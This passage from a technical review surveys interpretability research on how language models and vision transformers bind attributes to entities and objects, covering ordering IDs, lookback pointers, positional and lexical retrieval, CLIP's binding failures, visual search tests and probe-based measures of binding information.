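In one example, a passage puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about Box X. A second passage puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and ends with a question about Box C. The researchers copied the output of some heads from the model's run on the second passage into its run on the first. The answer should change to "computer" if those heads carry the object itself, or to "cross", the third object in the first passage, if they carry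 its position. In the two middle groups of heads, 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried position.

After further tests, Prakash and colleagues speculated that the model counts object-box pairs from the beginning of the passage. With random words added at the start of one passage, copying the transmitters' output still produced the predicted object about 35% of the time. Extra words between the object and its box made no more difference. But the rate fell to 25% when an extra object and box were added at the start and left out of the prediction. These rates are well above chance, but low enough that position can be only part of the explanation. The wording also mattered, since changing "is in" to "is not in" for the relevant box reduced the rate to 18%.

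The circuit also remained in place after further training. Two versions of Llama-7B trained on arithmetic found the right object 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model. The original 72 heads alone reproduced at least 88% of that performance. When the researchers copied the value fetchers' output from the improved models into the original, the original matched their performance. The extra training had mainly improved this last step and left the method unchanged.

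### From arbitrary labels to order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in activation space that represents this kind of order. Using the same boxes, they took the activations at the box's label in the final sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction according to the box's place in the list, which Dai and colleagues call the ordering ID.

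Moving the activations along that direction changed the answer. One passage listed a coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and a meat, each in its own box. The correct answer for the first box was "coffee", but the model answered "stone" after one step along the direction and "map" after two. The next four steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain the repeats and gaps this way: each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. This fits the earlier finding that IDs lie in a continuous space.

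Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction represented the number of boxes that came before a box or the number of words, by adding opening phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that". Values along the direction correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the length of the phrase. In another test, they put a long run of "ah, ah" between the first pair and the second. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object, although an "ah" now stood where that object had been. They found similar directions in Llama3-8B and in models from the Qwen and Pythia families.

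The 2024 results suggest that a binding ID is something close to "first", "second" or "third". In the 2023 account it was an abstract label, and any two labels would do if they were different enough. Feng and Steinhardt could not have seen the difference, because the first person in their passages always went with the first country. Their position swaps don't contradict the new reading, because they changed a word's apparent position only after the model had computed its activations, which could already contain "first" or "second". An ordering ID would also explain why IDs transfer between tasks, since coloured shapes have an order just as people do.

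However, the direction mainly represents when something was mentioned, whether or not the passage connects it to anything. Dai and colleagues rewrote some passages to remove any stated connection between the objects and boxes, for example by saying that the bell and Box F were scattered around. The values for each object and its corresponding box were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. In ordinary passages, the order of mention usually matches which objects and boxes belong together. When several objects shared one box, objects and boxes that belonged together also had closer values than arbitrary pairs, so the model could still use order to help match them.

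Dai and colleagues studied only the activations in the final sentence, so their results do not show how the model assigns each item its place as it reads the list. They also inferred the change in binding from the model's answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) built on the idea and describes ordering IDs as the basic references a model uses to track characters, objects and their states. But Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models have to combine it with other information.

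## 2025 and 2026: position, content and pointers in longer texts

A model that has an ordering ID such as "second" still has to get from it to the word that answers the question. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced that step in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The containers are opaque, so the right answer is "unknown" if that character did not see anyone fill it.

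### Addresses and pointers

The researchers found a pattern in Llama-3-70B that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token, next to information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. There, an attention head turns the pointer into a query that matches the key made from the address, and copies the information stored next to the address to the later token. This suits a model that processes the story before the question, because it can leave information in place and fetch only what the question requires.

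Answering what Carla believes about her own container takes two lookbacks:

1. The activations at "coffee" contain the ordering IDs of Carla and her container, which serve as the address, and the ID "second drink". The question supplies matching pointers, so the last token receives "second drink".
2. "Second drink" now serves as the pointer. It matches an address at "coffee", and the last token receives the word itself.

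To separate the two steps, the researchers patched in the last token's activations from another story, in which Carla came first and the drink was tea. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories but is the first drink in the original one. The patch must therefore have carried the position "first" rather than a particular word.

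The model uses a third lookback when the story states that one character can watch the other. Patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This gap would appear if an address and a pointer had to match.

Results were similar in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But every story had only two characters and two containers, so a model only had to distinguish "first" from "second".

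### Three ways to reach the same word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups of words that belong together, such as a person and a food. They proposed that the last token can hold three kinds of information for finding the answer. Positional retrieval uses the group's place in the list. Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, for example by looking for whatever goes with "Tim". Reflexive retrieval uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

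All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of passages that make them disagree. In the original passage, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the last token's activations from the run on the second passage, just before the model retrieved its answer, and put them into the run on the original.

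| Retrieval | What the patch carries | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | – | Tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second passage, so the patch might have carried the answer itself instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers used second passages whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original passage. The model did not answer "cod" after the usual patch, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier activations therefore contained a pointer, which could not retrieve "cod" from a passage that lacked the word.

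A direct pointer helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" In the list, "Tim" comes before "tea", and tokens receive no information from later ones. The activations at "Tim" therefore cannot contain anything about tea, and a query for "tea" cannot find "Tim" by its content. However, the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". The "tea" in the question then picks up this pointer from the "tea" in the list, and the last token follows it back to "Tim". For "What does Tim love?", lexical retrieval is enough, because "tea" comes after "Tim" and can hold a copy of the name.

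A model could answer both questions using position, since the representation of "Tim" can encode "fourth" without any information about what follows. The model needs the pointer when position is unreliable and the answer appears in the text before the word the question mentions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this account by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B. For questions that needed the pointer, blocking attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. For questions that lexical retrieval could answer, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the queried word to all the listed words in every layer. The model can get the queried word's identity from the word itself, but it has to retrieve the pointer from the list.

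### Why position fails in the middle of a list

The patching experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. With 20 groups, position determined most of the patched answers at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% in the middle. Lexical and reflexive retrieval accounted for many of the rest. When none of these three mechanisms predicted the answer, the model usually named something from a group close to the position in the patch.

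The 20% is how often the model gave the answer indicated by position when the researchers made position conflict with the lexical and reflexive information, so it is not an accuracy score. When they made position agree with the lexical or reflexive information, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

They summarised the results in a formula. Let $p$, $l$ and $r$ be the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. The score of group $i$ is

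$$y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i;\,p,\,\sigma_p^2) + w_L(l)\,[i=l] + w_R(r)\,[i=r]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. Lexical and reflexive retrieval each support a single group. Positional retrieval spreads its support over a bell curve centred on $p$, with a width $\sigma_p$ that depends on the place in the list. If the width is half a place, the next group gets 14% as much support as the correct one. If the width is three places, the next group gets 95% as much, so position hardly distinguishes the two.

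The researchers fitted the formula to patches of Gemma-2-2B covering all 8,000 combinations of $p$, $l$ and $r$. Each group in this task consisted of a person, a kind of music and an instrument. The table shows how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual ones on combinations held back from the fitting, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
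|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of retrieval | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the pointer does the most harm when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the queried word does the most harm when the answer comes last, as expected from the argument about left-to-right attention. Exact position alone does worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The full formula's 95% agreement measures how well it matches the model's probabilities after a patch, not how often the model is right.

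The number of groups in a list matters more than the number of words. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded short lists with filler sentences to match the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for unpadded short lists. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, lexical retrieval weakened, and position became almost uninformative for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

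The prompt may also change which method the model uses. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined passages in which someone removes an object from a box. Removing an object also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that depended on position. This pattern largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples.

### A grid of entities and relations

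One ordering number per group is not enough when a passage gives several facts of different kinds about each person. Suppose that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To find Berlin, a model needs both the person and the relation:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

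Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that activations in language models are arranged much like this table. They studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on passages that another language model had rewritten as short stories. The passages covered five subject areas, and each had three entities and up to four relations. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions most closely related to given labels, to look for the entity and relation numbers in the activations at each attribute, such as "Berlin". Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and they used layer 15 for most of the analysis. Plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid with one cell for each entity-relation pair.

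To see whether the models use the grid, they asked questions by analogy: if Sean goes with Phoenix, what does Jose go with? "Phoenix" supplies relation 1 and "Jose" supplies entity 2, so the answer is Austin. They then moved the activation of a word in the question by one step along the grid:

$$h' = h + \alpha W^\top s$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ is the matrix that reads off the grid coordinates, $s$ is the average step from one number to the next, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Moving "Phoenix" from relation 1 to relation 2 should favour Berlin. Such changes lowered the original answer's score and raised the expected answer's score in both models and all five subject areas. Changing the entity number, or either number at the last token, had a similar effect.

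Dai and colleagues found that disturbing the activations along the grid directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Disabling the attention heads most involved in using the grid also did far more damage than disabling random heads. In other passages, they changed the order of facts about the second and third entities but kept the relation numbers from the first entity. The directions learned from ordinary passages still predicted these numbers fairly well, so the relation number can't be just the fact's place in the sentence.

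The grid reflects meaning as well as order. Attributes attached by relations with similar meanings, such as disliking and hating a job, had similar positions in it. Directions learned in one subject area often predicted the numbers poorly in another until Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two areas' activations. They calculated that difference separately for each cell, which may have revealed part of the answer. In some cases the added vector alone predicted the numbers better than the unadjusted activations did. The evidence for a grid within each subject area is therefore stronger than for one shared by all of them.

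Natural text is a harder test. On a standard collection of documents with labelled relations, Dai and colleagues recovered the numbers best from passages similar to those they had used to learn the directions. They did not patch these passages, so the result shows only that the information was sometimes readable. Their work also does not explain what determines which words get a number, or what happens when a word that was an attribute becomes an entity later in the text.

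All these accounts involve order of mention. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by editing the model's state after a question but before the answer. The question moves the state to an address, such as the one for the third stated fact, and the passage determines what that address contains. The addresses of later facts are closer together, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the most overlap in the middle of a list. Both findings could be true, because the last item has a close neighbour on only one side.

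### What architecture changes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw similar results in every model family and suggested that the mixture of three kinds of retrieval was universal. However, all nine of their models marked position the same way, by rotating queries and keys in every attention layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching on 22 models, nine of which, including Google's Gemma-4, vary the position signal from layer to layer.

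All 22 models used the same three kinds of retrieval, but in different proportions. Positional retrieval was the most common kind in all 13 models with uniform rotation, while either lexical or reflexive retrieval was the most common in each of the other nine. Among the answers that one of the three kinds could explain, positional retrieval accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4.

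These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small 665-million-parameter models that another group had trained with the same settings. One marks position and attends to all earlier text in every layer. In the other two, every second layer attends to only 128 tokens, and one of these two models marks position only in those short-range layers.

| Measure | Position in every layer, all long-range | Position in every layer, half short-range | Position in short-range layers only |
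|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to lexical and reflexive answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the ordering ID | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy of a probe for the paired object | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Finding every value listed under one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
| Finding one key among four that share half their words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |

Removing the position signal from the long-range layers reduced the use of position, but short-range attention alone did not. With the signal removed, the layers that mark position cover only a small part of the text, and the layers that cover all of it get position only indirectly. Enouen and Galhotra propose that this makes it harder to number the items in a long list, so the model relies more on content. The model that relied more on content was better at collecting everything relevant and worse at telling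 similar items apart.

### How the mechanisms form in training

These results do not necessarily contradict Li and Webb's finding that training data matters more than architecture, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Webb tested whether a network learns an abstract code at all, with only two pairs to keep apart. Enouen and Galhotra measured how much models rely on order among 20 items, and they did not vary the training data. Data could determine whether a network learns abstract IDs, and architecture could determine how well those IDs work in a long list.

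Besides the binding task described earlier, Li and Webb trained networks to continue patterns made of arbitrary tokens. Given two new tokens, a network should repeat the first after an example of the form ABA and the second after ABB. To test whether the networks represent the pattern abstractly, separately from the tokens, they swapped the pattern in the activations at the end of the example, using an average difference as in the binding ID experiments. If the representation is abstract, the answer should switch to the other new token.

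| Training data | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | About 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens, two patterns | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, two patterns | Close to 100% |

The networks trained on 200 examples never learned to handle new ones. With 100 tokens and two patterns, however, networks answered new examples correctly but showed little sign of an abstract code. They could apparently succeed using statistics on which tokens appear where. When Li and Webb trained such networks with each token always in the same role, and then reversed the roles, the networks failed.

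More training eventually changed the method. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of zero when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer network took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

Varied data also favoured abstract IDs in the binding task. Li and Webb estimated the IDs from one half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the IDs did not depend on particular words. In the transformer, two attention heads in the first layer were mainly responsible for retrieving the ID at the repeated entity, and heads in several later layers retrieved the attribute.

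Work by Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière also points to a change of method. According to *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, they trained a transformer on simple programs, and it moved through three phases, from shallow rules of thumb to systematic variable binding. In large language models, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* finds that addresses based on order of mention form early in training. Li and Webb's networks were small, learned a single task and developed only some of the heads that large language models use for such patterns. It is unknown how far Li and Webb's results carry over to training on ordinary text.

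### Two pairs on one token

The ambiguity of sums can return when one token has to carry information about two entities. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B, using 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. At the end of each sentence, a probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well.

The model represented the current and previous characters in different "slots". The direction for "the current character is brave" had little in common with the one for "the previous character is brave", and the average correlation between the slots' weights was 0.11. The matrices $A$ and $B$ similarly gave red a different vector in each object. But the slots also differed in which traits they represented as similar, so neither is a rotated copy of the other.

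The model made only limited use of the previous character's slot. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", it used the information about Alice at Bob's tokens to work out who came after Alice. But changing that information had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone was tall or which character was tall. Changing the activations at Alice's own tokens did affect those answers. A probe can therefore find Alice's height at Bob's tokens even though the model hardly uses it there to answer questions about who is tall.

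Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences that attached two pairs to one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here a reader has to link "food" to Alice as the thing prepared and to Bob as the thing consumed. People find this easy, but Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models such as DeepSeek-R1 often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better when "food" came before the names, which lets each name carry one of the facts.

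Even 75% accuracy is weak evidence of success, because a model could reach it by storing one fact per word and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models when Bogdan and Lindsey ran the test, succeeded most consistently. The test measured only these models' answers, so it doesn't show whether they learned to keep two bindings on one token or found a way to avoid having to.

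## 2022 to 2026: binding in vision transformers

Image models often have to put a whole scene into one vector, where the ambiguity of sums should do the most harm. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, is a well-studied example. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. To label a picture, CLIP picks the text whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

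In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose the right label from five. With one object in the picture, it was right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of combinations. With two objects, the wrong labels included some that paired one object's colour with the other's shape. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere with the right label "red cube", the alternatives included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". CLIP's accuracy fell to between 7% and 31%.

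Random guessing among five labels would give 20% accuracy. A model that recognised the colours and shapes but not their pairing could rule out only the labels with an absent feature, leaving three to guess from and giving 33%. CLIP's best result was close to 33%, and almost all of its errors got either the colour or the shape right. Further training on the task raised accuracy to 87% for the combinations used in training, but accuracy fell to 0.25% for new ones. CLIP had apparently learned the particular combinations rather than how to bind colours to shapes.

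Later work found that CLIP's vectors do contain information about which attributes belong to which objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the failure appears when CLIP compares an image with a text. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects, so a probe can recover the objects from the image vector or the text vector alone. Unlike a sum of features, this sum preserves the pairing of colours and shapes, as long as the vector for a red cube is more than "red" plus "cube". But CLIP builds its object vectors from colours and shapes by a complicated rule. If the image and text encoders follow different rules, CLIP can fail to match an image with the right text even when each encoder distinguishes the two scenes.

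### Scenes whose objects share features

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, had similar trouble. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 the kind of search task that Treisman and Gelade had given people. All four models found a green circle among red circles every time, even with 50 items. When they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five items and much less often with more.

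Larger displays might be harder for reasons unrelated to binding, so Campbell and colleagues also varied how many features the objects shared. When the models described every object in a picture, they made the most errors in pictures with the most "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and wrongly joining their features could produce a yellow X. When the models counted objects, accuracy dropped sharply above about five, but it also depended on shared features. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape and lowest when all the objects looked the same.

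Campbell and colleagues also take these errors as evidence that the models represent colour and shape separately and reuse them across objects, which helps the models describe new combinations. A model with a separate unit for every combination would not be expected to report a yellow X that wasn't there.

Stronger models have largely overcome the search failure. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right 50% and 54% of the time, no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90% without written reasoning and 98% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached 98%.

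Wick used the length of a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for human reaction time. When the red T was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each extra letter, but it wrote no extra tokens when all the other letters were black Ts. People's search times show a similar pattern, but GPT-5.5, unlike people, added fewer tokens per letter when the target was absent than when it was present. Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens in total and still found the target, so a long written search isn't necessary. However, it was right on only 51 of 100 trials when it had to rule out a tilted bar among upright ones. That task involves a single feature, so the failure can't be a binding error.

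Small models that answer at once still struggle to find objects defined by a combination of features. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared three lightweight Google models with 1,250 people who searched the same pictures for a plain yellow square or cube. The models made errors on fewer than 5% of trials when colour alone identified the target. In the harder conjunction searches, with up to 256 items, the error rate reached 40% to 50%. Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates ranked in much the same order as people's (correlation 0.82).

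The kinds of error differed, however. In the largest displays of blue squares and yellow circles, the models reported a nonexistent yellow square more than half of the time, which looks like an illusory conjunction. But when 3D scenes also contained textured yellow cubes, the models often missed the target. These results suggest that a model gives a default answer when a scene is too crowded. An error rate alone therefore can't show how often a model joined the wrong features.

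### Measuring binding information

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of default answers by measuring what a model's activations contain, not what the model replies. Their measure uses the object code $O$ described earlier, which records whether each possible combination of features is present. The binding information in a representation $Z$ is

$$B(Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the representation and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits.

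Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with probes. For each possible object in turn, a probe uses the activations and the answers for earlier objects to estimate the probability that the object is present. The probe's average loss, which measures how wrong these probabilities are, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. Subtracting the loss from $H(O)$ gives a cautious estimate of how much information the activations carry about the objects, and this estimate will be too low if the probe is weak.

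The experiment tested DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, on the 18-object pictures described earlier. Eight colours and eight shapes gave 64 possible objects, and the test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that were absent from the probes' training data. A perfect probe would recover all 39.9 bits.

| Probe | What it reads | Bits recovered | Share of binding information | Share of what features leave open |
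|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | All patch tokens | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The last column corrects for what can be inferred from the features alone. A picture with no red cannot contain a red square, so a list of features rules out some objects. The summary token contains about 5.4 bits of this information, which accounts for nearly all of the linear probe's 5.7 bits. Only 0.3 bits remain, out of the roughly 33 that a perfect list of features would leave undetermined.

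This result is evidence against a conjunction code in the summary token. If the token had a separate direction for each combination, the linear probe would have done well, because it could read each combination with one weighted sum. The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but did only slightly better, so most of the readable information seems to have a quadratic form.

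A quadratic probe computes

$$\ell = x^\top W x + b$$

where $x$ contains the summary token's activations. It multiplies pairs of numbers in $x$ before adding them up, so it can detect that two numbers match. A small example, which is an illustration and not a measurement, shows why this matters for binding. Suppose the summary token stores a tag $r$ for red and a tag $s$ for square. Each tag is $+1$ for one object and $-1$ for the other. Red and square belong together if the tags are $(+1, +1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and apart if they are $(+1, -1)$ or $(-1, +1)$. A linear probe computes $\alpha r + \beta s + \gamma$. Its average is $\gamma$ over the two cases where the features belong together and also $\gamma$ over the two where they don't, so no choice of weights separates them. The product $rs$ is $+1$ in the first two cases and $-1$ in the other two.

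Huang and colleagues also tried a version that builds each object's probe from a colour part and a shape part:

$$\ell_{red\ square} = (U_{red}\,x) \cdot (V_{square}\,x) + b$$

All red objects share $U_{red}$, and all square objects share $V_{square}$. This probe had a sixth of the parameters but recovered only 2.4 bits less. Much of the binding information in the summary token is therefore a match between a vector that depends on the colour and one that depends on the shape. Huang and colleagues call this a conjunctive encoding of objects, but did not test whether the matching vectors contain anything about the features themselves. The result would also fit tags like those in the example.

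The attention probe instead learns a query for each possible object and scores every patch token against it. It then takes a weighted average of the tokens and applies a quadratic probe to the result. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always went to one of its patches. The patch tokens thus contain nearly all the information about which colour goes with which shape, but about half of it is lost or becomes unreadable in the summary.

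In other tests, the measure, which is a share of what features leave undetermined, fell when binding should be harder. It fell from 59% to 45% in DINOv2-Large as objects hid more of one another. For CLIP, it rose from 48% to 56% on coloured shapes when the model received higher-resolution pictures.

CLIP also doesn't use everything a probe can read from its activations. They contain about half of the attribute-object pairings, but CLIP chooses a label by comparing two vectors, and this comparison can't recover those pairings.

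### Patches of the same object

Before a model can assign a colour to a car, it has to work out which patches show that car. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches in a photograph belonged to the same object. If $x$ and $y$ are the two patches' activations, their best probe computes

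$$p = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The two matrices project the patches into a smaller space, and the dot product measures how well they match there. An attention head compares a query with a key in nearly the same way.

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with image labels and 82.9% on CLIP. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Since these models have similar architectures, Li and colleagues concluded that binding depends on what a model learns to do.

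A linear probe did much worse, but we can infer little about the models from that. The probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, so its result for a patch of one car and a patch of another is exactly halfway between its results for two patches of the first car and two patches of the second. It therefore can't score both same-car pairs above the mixed pair. A probe that identified each patch's class, such as "car", and then checked whether the classes matched provides a more informative comparison. It also did worse than the quadratic probe, which suggests that the activations distinguish objects within a class.

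Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe mostly linked patches of the same car. Towards the top layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A patch's position in the picture also became harder to read in the deeper layers, so the network may use position to keep similar objects apart and then discard it.

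Li and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that the probe reads. When they shuffled it randomly among a picture's patches, another network that used the activations to outline individual objects scored 28.2%, down from 35.1%. When they instead replaced it with the average for the object each patch belonged to, the score rose to 37.0%. But the method assumes that the probe separates binding from features cleanly, and they say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

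The probe's high accuracy depends partly on the distance between patches. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the probe becomes steadily less likely to link two patches of one object as they get further apart, whatever the object's size. The probability levels off above zero because a weaker part of the signal follows the object's class and does not depend on distance. The probe therefore does worse on large objects and tends to confuse separate objects of the same class. Overall accuracy can be high despite both weaknesses because nearby patches in most photographs usually belong together.

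### Heads that follow contours

Nearness and a continuous outline are both clues that two patches belong together. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use outlines. Their pictures contained two identical blobs placed close together, so neither colour nor shape could distinguish them. They used a quadratic probe to classify whether two patches came from the same blob. For comparison, they broke up the outlines by either rotating each patch in place or shuffling the patches within the area the blobs covered.

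In DINOv2, the probe was right for 98.7% of pairs when the blobs were intact and at most 87.2% when they were scrambled. Across seven models, scrambling lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Continuous outlines therefore help, but accuracy with scrambled blobs was still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so other clues, such as nearness, must account for much of the accuracy.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. They moved one patch on a blob's edge along a path, where its piece of outline lined up with its neighbours' at only one position. At each step, they measured how strongly the neighbouring patches attended to it. They repeated this with the patch rotated, which kept its contents but broke the line. Dividing the first result by the second gives an index of how much a head responds to continuity. A value of 8 means that attention is eight times as strong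 when the line is unbroken.

Every model had some heads with a high index, mostly in the first four layers. Attention in these heads peaked when the outline lined up and faded as the patch moved away. The same heads tended to score highly for blobs, open curves and objects in photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between sets of pictures. Untrained models had no such heads beyond their first layer.

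Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether these heads contribute to binding by replacing the outputs of the five highest-scoring ones with their averages. In at least one layer of each model, this typically reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and the difference was usually larger than when they replaced the outputs of random sets of heads. They call the result positive but "somewhat preliminary", partly because many models have more than five such heads, and the random sets probably included some of them.

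### Attention addresses

Two zebras in one photograph are a harder case, since they look alike and their outlines may overlap. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) designed a test that compares pairs of patches from one picture. The two patches come either from the same zebra (a same-object pair) or from different zebras (a different-object pair). For every same-object pair, the test includes a different-object pair with exactly the same separation, such as three patches down and one across. As a result, neither the animals' class nor the distance and direction between the patches can distinguish the two kinds of pair.

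The score is the probability that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. On one collection of photographs, distance alone scored 0.79 without the matching and fell to chance with it.

Sabri and colleagues compared eight vision transformers without training a probe. They used 102 pictures to choose the best layer and head for each measure and tested those choices on another 101. Similarity between the patches' residual streams scored 0.55 to 0.63. The best measures based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81 and beat residual similarity in every model. Values, the part of an attention head that carries content, were worse at distinguishing individuals but better at identifying their class. So these heads distinguish two zebras mainly by where each patch gets its information, while the information itself mostly shows that both are zebras.

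Patches of one object tend to look in the same region. If $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$ in the picture and $a_{ij}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to it, the average position that patch $i$ reads from is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, p_j$$

Sabri and colleagues call this the patch's attention address, which need not be the centre of the object. An address is just two numbers, but comparing addresses scored 0.87 in a selected attention head in layer 10 of DINOv2. Addresses also linked parts that look nothing alike. For example, when the task was to tell whether a head and torso belonged to the same person or to two different people, addresses scored 0.94, compared with 0.65 for residual similarity.

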